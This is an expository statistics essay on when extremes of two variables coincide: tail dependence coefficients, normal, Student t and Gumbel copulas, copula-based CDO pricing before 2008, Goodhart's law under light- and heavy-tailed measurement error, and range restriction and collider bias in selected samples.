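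According to the guide, a selection procedure that accepts only a candidate who ranks first on every trait will usually accept nobody, and the best candidate overall may not rank first on any trait.

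## When the extremes of two variables coincide

In the normal model, the chance that the same member of a population ranks highest on both variables falls toward zero as the population grows, at any correlation below 1. Other pairs of variables can look almost normal in the middle of the distribution and still have extremes that coincide. For some of these pairs, the chance levels off at 20 or 30 percent.

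### Percentiles instead of scores

Replacing every score with its percentile rank turns a joint distribution into its copula. A man who is 6 feet 7 inches tall has a height rank of 0.9996, because about one man in 2,300 is taller. Each variable is now spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the only information left is how the two sets of ranks are related. The copula function C(u, v) gives the share of cases below percentile u on the first variable and below percentile v on the second. If the variables are independent, C(u, v) equals uv.

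Cases that are extreme on both variables lie in the top right corner of the plot. For a cutoff u, such as 0.99, their share is 1 − 2u + C(u, u). To see why, start with everyone, subtract the share u that falls below the cutoff on each variable, and add back the cases subtracted twice. Dividing by 1 − u gives the chance that a case above the cutoff on X is also above it on Y. The tail dependence coefficient, χ, is the limit of this chance as the cutoff rises:

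χ = lim (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u), as u → 1.

*On the Relation Between Extremal Dependence and Concomitants* (Khorrami Chokami and Kratz, 2023) defines the coefficient the same way, but its formula mistakenly has a minus sign before C(u, u). If χ = 0, the variables are asymptotically independent, which is the condition in Sibuya's theorem. If χ is positive, some fixed share of the most extreme cases on X are equally extreme on Y, however high the cutoff.

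Unrelated variables have a χ of 0, but so do normal variables with a correlation of 0.9. A second coefficient, η, which Ledford and Tawn used in their work on joint tails, tells them apart. If a share p of cases is above the cutoff on each variable, the share above it on both is about

L(p) p^(1/η),

where L(p) changes more slowly than any power of p. For unrelated variables the joint share is p², so η = 1/2. Higher values mean that the extremes are positively associated, and χ can be positive only if η = 1. In the normal model the joint share is about p^(2/(1+ρ)), as the corner argument showed, so η = (1 + ρ)/2. That is 0.75 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.95 at ρ = 0.9.

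### Three copulas that agree in the middle

The Student t distribution resembles the bell curve but has heavier tails, especially when a parameter called its degrees of freedom (ν) is low. Its copula depends on ν and ρ. The Gumbel copula has a single parameter, θ, which is 1 for unrelated variables and rises as they become more dependent:

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)).

The comparison uses ρ = 0.5 for the normal copula, ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4 for the Student t, and θ = 1.5 for the Gumbel, so that all three have the same Kendall's τ, 1/3. Kendall's τ is the chance that two random people come in the same order on both variables, minus the chance that they come in opposite orders. In a group of two, the chance of a double top is therefore 2/3 for each copula. The table gives the chance that Y is above a cutoff when X is.

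| Cutoff on both variables | Normal | Student t | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 99th percentile | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Limit (χ) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The normal, Student t and Gumbel copulas are almost indistinguishable at the median. At the 99.9th percentile, joint extremes are about five times as common under the Student t copula as under the normal one, and nearly eight times as common under the Gumbel.

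The limit for the Student t copula follows from a formula that Dombry and colleagues give for its extremes:

χ = 2 T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))).

T(x) is the share of a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom that lies below x. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, x is −1.29 and T(x) is 0.127, so χ is 0.25. If ρ is 0 instead, χ is still about 0.08, so uncorrelated variables can still have dependent extremes.

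For the Gumbel copula, C(u, u) simplifies to u^k, where k = 2^(1/θ). Near the top of the scale, u^k is about 1 − k(1 − u). Putting this into the definition of χ gives

χ = 2 − 2^(1/θ),

which is 0.41 at θ = 1.5. The Gumbel copula has this dependence only at the top. Among the bottom 1 percent on X, only about 7 percent are also in the bottom 1 percent on Y, and that share falls to zero as the cutoff is lowered further. The best performers can therefore coincide while the worst come apart.

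### A shared cause with a heavy tail

Suppose X = F + A and Y = F + B, where F is a cause that both variables share, A affects only X, and B affects only Y. If the three causes are independent and have the same standard deviation, the correlation between X and Y is 0.5.

If all three causes are normally distributed, an extreme X usually comes from a fairly large F together with a fairly large A. Being +3 SD on both is about 8,000 times as likely as being +6 SD on F and average on A. But A has no effect on Y, so much of what makes X so high in these cases doesn't raise Y. The same thing happens in Lewis's toy model of wealth.

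Each cause could instead have a heavy tail, on which doubling the threshold divides the share of cases above it by eight. If one case in 1,000 has an F above some high value, one in 8,000 has an F above twice that value, but only one in a million has both F and A above the original value. A single huge cause is therefore much more likely than two large ones at once, so an extreme X nearly always comes from F alone or from A alone, equally often. If it comes from F, Y is extreme too, and if it comes from A, Y is usually ordinary. So χ is 1/2, although the correlation is the same as in the normal case.

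Insurance claims for houses and cars, for example, may be only weakly related in most years, but a major earthquake raises both.

The Student t copula has a similar shared cause, but it multiplies the scores instead of adding to them. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil start from two normal scores with correlation ρ, both multiplied by the same random factor, which is occasionally very large. A large factor makes both scores extreme even if they are uncorrelated, though they may then be extreme in opposite directions.

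Heavy tails in two correlated variables do not by themselves make their extremes coincide. Raising e to the power of each score in a normal pair gives both variables heavy tails, but it leaves every rank unchanged, so χ is still 0. The shared cause must have a heavy tail, at least as heavy as those of the separate causes A and B. Otherwise, A and B produce nearly all the extremes.

### Where the chance of a double top settles

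When χ is positive, the chance of a double top approaches a positive limit, p, as the population grows. Dombry and colleagues show that p is at least χ/2 and at most χ, and that it equals Kendall's τ for the two maxima. In principle, if someone took many large samples, recorded only the highest X and the highest Y in each, and calculated τ across the samples, the result would be the chance that the same case had both the highest X and the highest Y in a sample.

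For the Gumbel copula the maxima follow the same copula as the individual cases, so p is the τ of the original variables, 1 − 1/θ. The chance in a group of any size n is also exact:

p + (1 − p)/n.

This follows from the formula for the chance of a double top, n E[W^(n−1)], where W is the share of the population that a random case beats on both variables. For the Gumbel copula, the probability that W is at most w is w − (1 − p) w ln w, and integrating gives the result. With θ = 1.5, the chance of a double top is 67 percent among two people, 40 percent among ten, and 33 percent among either 1,000 or a million. In the corresponding normal model, the chance among a million people is only about 0.4 percent.

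The Student t copula has no such simple formula, but Demarta and McNeil point out that its maxima closely follow a Gumbel copula. A Gumbel copula with the same χ of 0.25 has a p of about 20 percent, and evaluating the exact expression numerically gives the same figure.

In the model with heavy-tailed causes, the probability that the same member of the population ranks first on both variables approaches 1/3 as the population grows. For one member to rank first on both, the largest F in the population has to exceed both the largest A and the largest B, and each of the three is equally likely to be the largest.

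In the normal model, the shortlist needed for an even chance of including the best performer on Y grows with the pool. With heavy-tailed causes, the top three on X include the best on Y about 48 percent of the time in any large pool. Adding a few dozen more names hardly helps, because half the time the highest Y comes from a large B, and that person's X is ordinary.

Khorrami Chokami and Kratz extended Joshi and Nagaraja's theory of shortlists to positive χ because they consider asymptotic independence too restrictive for most applications. They cite the financial crisis, the pandemic and the rise in cyberattacks, in which many things went wrong together. These examples are reasons to expect dependent extremes in finance and insurance, but weaker reasons to expect them between human traits, where a single dominant cause of extreme scores is less common.

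Weather has dominant causes of this kind. Dombry and colleagues studied daily temperatures at 424 American weather stations from 1911 to 2010, and estimated how likely it was that the same event caused extremes at different stations. Cold extremes coincided over larger areas than hot ones. One explanation they offer is that extreme cold often comes from high-pressure systems, which last longer and cover more ground than warm fronts.

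### Credit defaults before 2008

The best-known dispute about joint extremes concerns collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans and divides the losses into slices. The lower slices absorb the first losses, so the top slice loses money only if a large share of the loans default. Its value therefore depends heavily on how likely borrowers are to default together.

In the early 2000s, the actuary David X. Li pioneered the use of the normal copula to price CDOs. In a common version of the model, each borrower has a hidden score, which can represent the value of their assets, and a normal copula links the scores. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a cutoff set to match their individual risk of default.

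Suppose two borrowers each have a 1 percent risk of default and their scores correlate at 0.5. The normal and Student t copulas each have the same dependence in both tails, so the figures for the 99th percentile also apply to defaults. The chance that both borrowers default is 0.13 percent under the normal copula and 0.29 percent under the Student t copula with 4 degrees of freedom. If each borrower's risk is only 0.1 percent, the chance that both default is almost five times as high under the Student t copula as under the normal.

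The difference can be greater in a large pool. Suppose a pool contains thousands of similar loans, each with a 2 percent risk of default, whose scores correlate at 0.2, and an investor loses money only if more than a fifth of them default. With the same correlation and the same risk for each loan, the chance of a loss is 0.18 percent under the normal copula and 2.1 percent under the Student t copula. If defaults really followed the Student t, the chance of a loss would be more than ten times what an investor who relied on the normal copula had estimated.

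Critics have blamed the normal copula for this kind of error, and some count it among the causes of the 2008 crisis. *Maxima of a Triangular Array of Multivariate Gaussian Sequence* (Hashorva, Peng and Weng, 2014) makes the narrower statistical point that models with asymptotic independence can seriously understate extreme probabilities in practice. Another objection is that the model used a fixed correlation, while correlations between assets tend to rise in a downturn. Critics also faulted the industry for continuing to use simple versions of the model after recognizing they were inadequate. Haugh's course notes, *An Introduction to Copulas* (2016), describe copula modeling as a source of controversy during the crisis and since.

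Defenders of quantitative finance can reply that specialists knew about these weaknesses and that some in the industry tried to correct them before the crisis. *Estimating the tail dependence coefficient* (Frahm and two coauthors, 2005) already warned that ordinary correlation can be a poor guide to dependence in financial markets. *Quantitative Risk Management* (Embrechts, Frey and colleagues, 2020), a course based on a standard textbook, quotes Steven Shreve's 2008 line "Don't blame the quants" and maintains that mathematical methods help to manage risk if people apply them correctly and honestly.

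The loan pool example gives some support to this defense. With the normal copula, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the chance of a loss to about 2.0 percent, and raising each loan's risk from 2 to 5 percent instead increases it to about 2.3 percent. Either change has about the same effect as switching to the Student t copula, so heavy losses on a supposedly safe slice do not show that the copula was at fault. The normal copula does understate joint extremes at a given correlation, but it is much harder to establish that this caused the crisis, because wrong inputs could have done as much damage.

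### Why χ is hard to estimate

The obvious way to estimate χ is to choose a high cutoff and count how many of the cases above it on X are also above it on Y. In a sample of 1,000, only ten cases are in the top 1 percent on X. On average, 1.3 of these are also in the top 1 percent on Y under the normal copula, 2.9 under the Student t and 4.2 under the Gumbel. But the count is three or more in about one in eight samples from the normal copula, and one or none in about one in six samples from the Student t. A single sample of this size is therefore often too small to distinguish a χ of 0 from one of 0.25.

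A lower cutoff provides more cases, but they are less extreme. At the 90th percentile, the normal copula gives a 32 percent chance that Y is above the cutoff when X is. That is higher than the true χ of the Student t copula, so someone who took it as an estimate of χ would conclude that the normal copula has strong tail dependence when it has none. Checking whether the share keeps falling as the cutoff rises helps, but the highest cutoffs, which matter most, have the fewest cases.

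Another approach is to assume a family of copulas and fit it to all the data. This gives steadier estimates, but the choice of family can determine in advance whether χ is 0. A fitted normal copula has a χ of 0 at any correlation below 1, and a fitted Gumbel copula has a positive χ whenever θ is above 1. Frahm used simulations to compare methods that make strong, weak or no assumptions about the copula.

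The scarcity of extreme data also makes it hard to estimate the limiting chance of a double top. In one simulation with a true limit of 0.25, Dombry and colleagues estimated the limit from the Kendall's τ of pairs of maxima. When each maximum covered one event, the estimates averaged 0.47 with 20 pairs and 0.46 with 100. The larger sample cut the SD of the estimates from 0.13 to 0.06 but left almost all of the bias. When each maximum covered ten events, the average fell to 0.31. But with a fixed amount of data, covering more events with each maximum leaves fewer maxima from which to calculate τ.

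## How the shape of the error's tail changes the result

An exam, a job test or a citation count measures something that people care about, but with some error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this as

M = G + ξ.

G is the goal, M is the measure that someone can observe and select on, and ξ is the error. In most of the paper the error is independent of the goal. If ε is the SD of the error divided by the SD of the goal, the correlation between M and G is

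ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

A correlation of 0.9 therefore means the error is about half as spread out as the goal (ε = 0.48). Errors with very different tails can have the same ε, so ρ alone doesn't determine what happens among the highest values of M.

The paper is about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to the goal once people use it as a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the top fraction α of cases on M and calculate the correlation between M and G within that group. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero, so that raising M does not improve G, and strong if it is negative, so that raising M makes G worse.

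### How goal and error divide a large sum

When M is extremely high and the goal and the error are both normal, they usually share M's excess over its average, like the normal causes in the earlier shared-cause model, because each further SD from the average cuts the normal density by a larger factor than the last. If they also have the same SD, each is expected to supply half of the excess. More generally, the goal's expected share is ρ², or 81 percent at ρ = 0.9. This is the same multiplier that shrinks an unbiased estimate in its own units.

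A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution whose density falls as a fixed power of x. Suppose two terms are each at least 1, have densities proportional to x^(−3.5), and add up to 20. A split of 19 and 1 is then more than 300 times as likely as an even split. If only the error has a tail like this, the error is almost always the large term when M is extreme, so an extreme M provides almost no information about G.

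The exponential distribution is the borderline case. If both terms have density e^(−x), every way of splitting a total of 20 between them has joint density e^(−20), so all splits are equally likely.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results for independent errors. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential curve and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal among cases with M above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than usual) and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, that average returns to the population average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post, draws on this to advise optimizing as hard as you like if the error is light-tailed and holding back if it is heavy-tailed. It calls the pattern in Lewis's essay a sort of weak Goodhart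 effect.

### Three errors with the same correlation

The table gives the average goal among the selected cases, in SDs above the population average, for three models. In the first, the goal and the error are both normal. In the other two, the goal is uniform (equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1), and the error is exponential in one and a power law with density proportional to x^(−3.5) in the other. The correlation between M and G is 0.9 in all three. A uniform goal can't be more than 1.73 SDs above the population average.

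| Selected on M | Normal goal, normal error | Uniform goal, exponential error | Uniform goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 49% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Top 10% | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Top 1% | 2.40 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.03 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| Top millionth | 4.45 | 1.25 | 0.03 |

The model makes little difference when selecting the top 49 percent, but selecting the top millionth gives an excellent result in the first model and an ordinary one in the last.

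In the normal model, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation within the selected group falls to zero, but extremely slowly. For small α it is roughly

1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α))).

When ρ = 0.9, the exact correlation between M and G is 0.54 within the top 1 percent of M, 0.36 within the top millionth and 0.30 within the top billionth. The measure is still worth pursuing, because each SD of M adds 0.9 SD to the expected value of G, however high M already is. The correlation falls only because the selected cases have very similar values of M, so other causes account for a larger share of the variation in G.

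With the exponential error, the average goal among selected cases reaches a plateau once the threshold on M is above 1, the highest possible goal. Every selected case then needs some error to pass the threshold. An exponential error has the same expected excess over any threshold, so raising the threshold reduces the number of cases but doesn't change the mix of goals among them. The correlation between M and G among these cases is exactly zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the variance of the uniform goal as 1 instead of 1/12, so their thresholds for this goal need correcting. With the right variance, the plateau at ρ = 0.9 begins at about the top 14 percent.

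The average goal can level off even when the goal has no maximum. If the goal is normal and the error exponential, it levels off at 1/ε SD, which is 2.06 SD at ρ = 0.9. This is why the theorem from Kwa and colleagues requires an error tail that falls faster than every exponential curve. An exponential error is light-tailed by the usual definition, and optimizing does no harm when the error has this shape, but past some point more optimizing brings no further benefit.

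With the power-law error, the average goal peaks at about the top 10 percent and then falls back toward the population average. In the top millionth, nearly every case is there because of its error.

### Why the correlation turns negative

It is easy to see why a huge error would hide the goal, but harder to see why a higher M should go with a lower G when the two terms are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain it by how far the error is likely to overshoot. A case with goal g passes the threshold m only if its error is at least m − g. For a power law with density proportional to x^(−β), the expected excess over a high threshold is proportional to the threshold, so the expected measure of a selected case with goal g is

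m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

The average measure of a selected case decreases as its goal value g increases. Suppose β = 3.5 and the threshold for selection is 4. A case with g = 0 needs an error of at least 4 to be selected, and its measure then averages about 6.7. A case with g = 1 needs an error of only 3, and its measure then averages 6. The case with the lower goal value is less likely to be selected, but it tends to rank higher if it is.

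The same reasoning explains the other two models. The expected excess of an exponential error doesn't depend on the threshold, so the correlation is zero. For a normal error, the expected excess shrinks as the threshold rises. Cases with higher goals need less error, so they overshoot by more, and the correlation is positive.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation can fall to about −0.5 even when the measure is almost perfect overall. This happens when β is near 4 and the error is very small, close to the threshold above which every selected case needs an unusually large error. As selection tightens further, the correlation rises back toward zero, because the spread in M keeps growing while the goal stays between 0 and 1.

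"Harmful" here means worse than looser selection. If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on M can't push the average goal below the population average, because a case with a higher goal is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. The power-law column in the table therefore falls toward zero but never below it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried a log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed but lighter than any power law. They had no proof for this case. In their numerical results, which they warned might be unreliable, the average goal rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before. The theorem on heavy-tailed errors applies to a log-normal error and a bounded goal, so the average must eventually return to 0.5, and the second rise is either temporary or an artifact.

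### When both tails are heavy

If the goal and the error both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail usually produces the extreme values of the measure M. Let the goal's density fall as g^(−γ) and the error's as x^(−β), so that a larger exponent means a lighter tail. If the goal has the heavier tail (γ < β), an extreme M nearly always comes from an extreme G, and the correlation at the top approaches 1, so the measure tracks the goal more closely as selection gets stricter. The most successful companies or books might be like this, if real success varies over many orders of magnitude and errors in measuring it don't.

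According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, the correlation approaches zero from below if the error has the heavier tail. They claim that the constant in their formula is positive, but this is true only if γ exceeds β by more than 1. With γ = 4 and β = 3.5, the constant is negative, and the correlation approaches zero from above.

In that range, the average goal keeps rising without limit as the threshold rises, although nearly every case is selected because of its error. With these exponents, raising the threshold a hundredfold makes an extreme M ten times less likely to have come from the goal. But when it does, the goal is a hundred times larger, so these rare cases add ten times as much to the average. Kwa and colleagues exclude this situation by requiring the goal's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than one power. Whether to select hard in such a population depends on whether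 the chooser wants a good typical result or a high average produced by rare successes.

### The 49 percent rule

El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than α = √(ρ^(−2) − 1), which equals ε. At ρ = 0.9, they say, nobody should select fewer than the top 49 percent. At ρ = 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If this held in general, most competitive admissions and hiring would do harm.

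The rule comes from the model with a uniform goal and a power-law error, where the fraction at which the correlation is clearly negative shrinks in proportion to ε as the error becomes very small. The rule drops the constant of proportionality. The theorem and the lemma behind it give different values for that constant, and both values rely on the mistaken variance.

Even in its own model, the rule is far too cautious at ρ = 0.9. In the table, the top 49 percent average 0.86 SD above the population mean on the goal, and the top 10 percent average 1.39 SD above it. The average falls back to 0.86 SD only when selection tightens to about the top 0.7 percent.

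The rule is less accurate in other models. Tighter selection never does harm when the error is exponential, and it always helps when the terms are normal. For the normal case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a separate rough limit, exp(−1/(2ε²)), and consider the correlation safely positive when the selected fraction is above it. At ρ = 0.99 this limit is about one in 50 billion, compared with 14 percent under the general rule. In their example with two power laws, ε is 1/256, so the general rule sets the limit at the top 0.4 percent, but they report that harm begins only at around the top one in four million.

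A high correlation doesn't make tight selection safe. How tight selection can safely be depends on the tails, which a single cutoff based on ρ can't account for.

### Combining several measures

Averaging several measures reduces the SD of the error, by a factor of √3 for three measures whose errors are independent and have the same SD. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average's error is still as heavy-tailed as the heaviest-tailed error in it, since one enormous error can shift the whole average. They suggest methods from robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

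The median is a simple example. Suppose three independent errors each exceed some high level in one case in 1,000, with a tail that falls as x^(−2.5). Their average exceeds that level in about one case in 5,000, usually because a single error is more than three times that level. The median exceeds it only if at least two of the errors do, which happens in about one case in 330,000. The median won't help if the errors share a cause, as when three reviewers are all impressed by the same misleading result.

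### A simulated recommender

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system. In each of 100 rounds, an algorithm recommends an item, represented by a number, and the user says whether they would prefer a higher or lower one. The algorithm moves its recommendation in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The user has an underlying preference of 0.2, but what they want also drifts toward what they have already consumed. The goal is the user's total satisfaction, which is higher the closer each item is to what they want at the time. The measure uses the same calculation, but with too small a value for the effect of consumption on the user's preferences.

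In one experiment, researchers drew 100,000 versions of an algorithm with different initial step sizes, and the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, less than 2 percent of the best version's 56,539.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice, and the design makes a dramatic result likely. In their formula, an exact match between item and preference scores 100,000 points in one round, while a miss of 0.1 scores about 100. The highest totals therefore depend on a few near-perfect matches, which a small mistake about the user's preferences can ruin. The step size determines both the goal and the error, so the theorems about independent errors don't cover this example. The example does show that a measure with a correlation of 0.8 can pick out a version that is almost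 worthless.

### When the error depends on the goal

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the error does not seem to be independent of the goal in practice. Without independence, selecting on M can leave the average goal below the population average, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which it falls without limit. In their case, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its upper tail is slightly heavier when the goal is worse. As selection tightens, it increasingly favors the cases with the heaviest tails, which are those where the goal is worst. The average falls very slowly. By a rough calculation, if the goal has an SD of 1 in the population, the threshold on M would have to be around 10^52 times the scale of the error for the average goal to reach −10.

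Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They also change the definitions, so the same model can have different labels in the two papers. Their labels depend mainly on what happens to the average goal as the threshold on M rises. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation at the top goes to zero but the average goal still approaches its maximum, or rises without limit if the goal has no maximum. It is weak if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the average goal falls to its minimum.

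| Goal and error | Average goal under ever tighter selection | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform goal, independent exponential error | Reaches a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to the population average | Strong | Weak |

In their first model, the goal and the error are both normal and may be correlated with each other. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal among cases with M above a high threshold m is approximately

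m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The fraction is the ordinary slope for predicting G from M, and it is the same at every value of M. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal has a larger variance than the error. This guarantees a positive slope, so Goodhart's law is always benign under their assumption. If the error has the larger variance and a strong negative correlation with the goal, the slope can be negative. But M is then misleading in the middle of the distribution too, and ordinary data would reveal the problem.

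In their second model the goal is exponential, with an average of 1, and the error is a power law whose size depends on the goal. For a case with goal g, the chance that the error exceeds x is

exp(−g[(x/η)^(b−1) − 1]),

where η is the smallest possible error and b is now the exponent of the power law. When g is close to zero, this chance falls very slowly as x rises, so nearly all the enormous errors belong to cases with almost no value. Selecting on M finds those cases, and the average goal falls to zero, its minimum. This is strong Goodhart under the new definition. For a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately (η/m)^(b−1).

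When the error is independent, a heavier tail lowers the average goal more. The formula here gives the opposite result. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the average goal is about 0.003 if b = 3.5 but only 0.0001 if b = 5, which gives the error a lighter tail. An error of 10 is harder to reach with the lighter tail, so only cases with an even smaller goal reach it.

But a threshold of 10 is also much more selective when the tail is lighter. The share of cases that pass it is about (η/m)^(b−1), the same as the average goal, so in this model the average goal among the top fraction α is about α for any b. Someone who selects the top 1 percent gets an average goal of about 0.01 with either tail. The ranking reverses when people use a fixed threshold on M and disappears when they select a fixed share of cases.

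Dependence between the error and the goal can also raise the average goal at extreme measures. Suppose the goal is again exponential with an average of 1, but each error is the goal multiplied by independent noise, as when estimates of large projects are off by larger amounts than estimates of small ones. If the tail of the noise falls as x^(−2.5), the average goal among the most extreme measures approaches 3.5. If the error had the same tail but were independent of the goal, that average would return to 1.

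In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for AI systems under heavy optimization, because the gap between what developers intend and what a system learns is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. But strong Goodhart also requires either a sufficiently heavy-tailed error or a dependence that gives the worst cases the largest errors. A dependence in the other direction improves the outcome. It is difficult to find out which of these holds because, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang note, people often have only a biased sample of the errors.

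## Why correlations shrink or reverse among selected elites

Studies of leading scientists or students at famous colleges mostly cover people who have already been selected, and selection changes correlations. Range restriction is the change in a correlation that comes from observing only part of a variable's range, such as the top tenth. Collider bias is a spurious association that appears when cases are selected on something that both variables influence. In the normal model, selecting on one variable weakens a correlation but can't reverse it. Selecting on a combination of the two variables can turn a substantial positive correlation negative.

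### Selecting on one variable

Suppose a study includes only the people with the highest X. In the equation Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z, this cuts the variance of X from 1 to some smaller value v but leaves the noise Z alone. The variance of Y becomes ρ²v + 1 − ρ², and the correlation becomes

r = ρ√v / √(ρ²v + 1 − ρ²).

For a normal X, v is 0.169 in the top 10 percent and 0.097 in the top 1 percent. A correlation of 0.5 in the whole population therefore falls to about 0.23 in the top 10 percent on X and 0.18 in the top 1 percent. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured.

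As with a normal goal and error, the slope doesn't change, and the correlation falls only because the selected people have similar X scores. In the top 1 percent, the SD of X is 0.31, while the SD of Y is still 0.88. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, uses the example of a study of age and athletic performance among college students only. Age would seem to matter little in such a study, although toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than healthy 20-year-olds.

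Selecting on Y, the outcome, flattens the slope. By symmetry, the correlation is the same as when the study selects on X, but in the top 1 percent on Y the best-fitting slope for predicting Y from X drops from 0.5 to about 0.06. People with a low X get into this group only if their noise is unusually favorable, which offsets most of their disadvantage.

Small was responding to a study of this kind by Levesque, Bezanson and Tremblay. They found that astronomers who had won competitive fellowships had widely varying scores on the physics GRE (an American test for admission to graduate school), and concluded that the test could not effectively predict success. The American Astronomical Society then called on graduate programs to drop the GRE or give it less weight. Small argued that successful people with low scores are poor evidence against the test, without claiming that the test was good.

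In the normal model, if scores and success correlate at 0.5, about 6 percent of the most successful 1 percent have below-average scores. But people with above-average scores are about 15 times as likely to reach that group as people with below-average scores. A study of only the most successful people can't detect this difference, because it has no data on everyone else.

### Selecting on a sum

In a causal diagram, a collider is a variable with more than one direct cause. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024) gives the example of admission to an Ivy College that accepts students for academic or athletic excellence without requiring both. A student there who is not a good athlete must be good academically, so the two abilities are negatively correlated among students even if they are unrelated among applicants.

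The size of the effect is easy to work out when selection is on the sum X + Y. With both variables in SD units, the sum has variance 2(1 + ρ), the difference X − Y has variance 2(1 − ρ), and the two are uncorrelated. In the normal model they are also independent, so selecting on the sum doesn't affect the difference. Let k be the share of the sum's variance that is left after selection. X is half of the sum plus the difference, and Y is half of the sum minus the difference. Their covariance is therefore a quarter of the sum's variance minus the difference's variance, and each has a variance equal to a quarter of the total of the two. Dividing one by the other gives

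r = (k(1 + ρ) − (1 − ρ)) / (k(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ)).

The sum is also normally distributed, so k takes the same values as v did. The table compares the two kinds of selection, again using calculated figures.

| Group kept | ρ = 0.5, selected on X | ρ = 0.5, selected on X + Y | ρ = 0.9, selected on X | ρ = 0.9, selected on X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 50% | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
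| Top 10% | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | −0.55 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

At ρ = 0.5, the correlation falls to zero when selection keeps roughly the top 44 percent on the sum, a group few people would call an elite. At ρ = 0.9, it reaches zero when selection keeps about the top one in 10,000. As selection on the sum tightens further, the correlation approaches −1, because everyone left has nearly the same total, so a higher X must come with a lower Y.

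Collider bias is also known as Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who described it in 1946. *Why entanglement?* (2022) simplifies his example to a hospital ward where every patient has the same symptoms, caused by one of two rare infections. A patient who doesn't have the first infection must have the second, so the infections look negatively correlated on the ward. The economist Arthur Pigou had already described a case in 1911 in which selection hid a real correlation.

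The bias can also be positive. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) reworks Berkson's figures on diabetes and gallbladder inflammation and finds a positive bias in one hospital sample and a negative one in another. The direction depends on how the two causes combine. Suppose two unrelated conditions each double a person's chance of going to hospital. If having both makes that chance four times as high, the conditions are still unrelated among patients. If the increase is less than fourfold, they are negatively associated among patients, and if it is more, they are positively associated. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) proves a general version of this rule. It also mentions a suspected real case, the "obesity paradox", in which obesity often appears to go with lower mortality among the chronically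 ill but goes with higher mortality in the general population.

If a college sets a separate minimum for each of two traits, traits that are unrelated among applicants remain unrelated among those it accepts. But it may then lose the applicants who are well above both minimums to a more prestigious college. The students who remain are near the minimum on at least one trait, which is why the lower tier of admitted students in Small's simulations shows a negative correlation even under separate minimums.

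A commenter on Lewis's essay repeated a claim that math and verbal SAT scores are negatively correlated within any given school, because its students have similar totals. Data from the College Board, which owns the test, make this doubtful as a general rule. *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA* (Marini, Westrick et al., 2024) gives the standard deviations of the two section scores and of the total, from which one can calculate the correlation between the sections. It is about 0.73 in the whole sample of college students and about 0.56 at the more selective public colleges, which is clearly lower but still well above zero. The second figure pools seven colleges, so the correlation within a single one could be lower.

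### Two predictors and an outcome

Admission usually involves both effects at once. In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (2017), Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school. Later success correlated at 0.6 with an entrance test and at 0.2 with school grades, and the test and grades were uncorrelated with each other. The school admitted the top 20 percent of applicants by the sum of test score and grades.

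In the sample shown, the predictors correlated at −0.71 among the admitted students. The formula gives −0.64 on average, but a group of 200 can easily differ from that by several hundredths. The correlation between the test and success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. Removing the part of the test score that school grades could predict raised the latter only to 0.40, so range restriction accounted for most of the loss.

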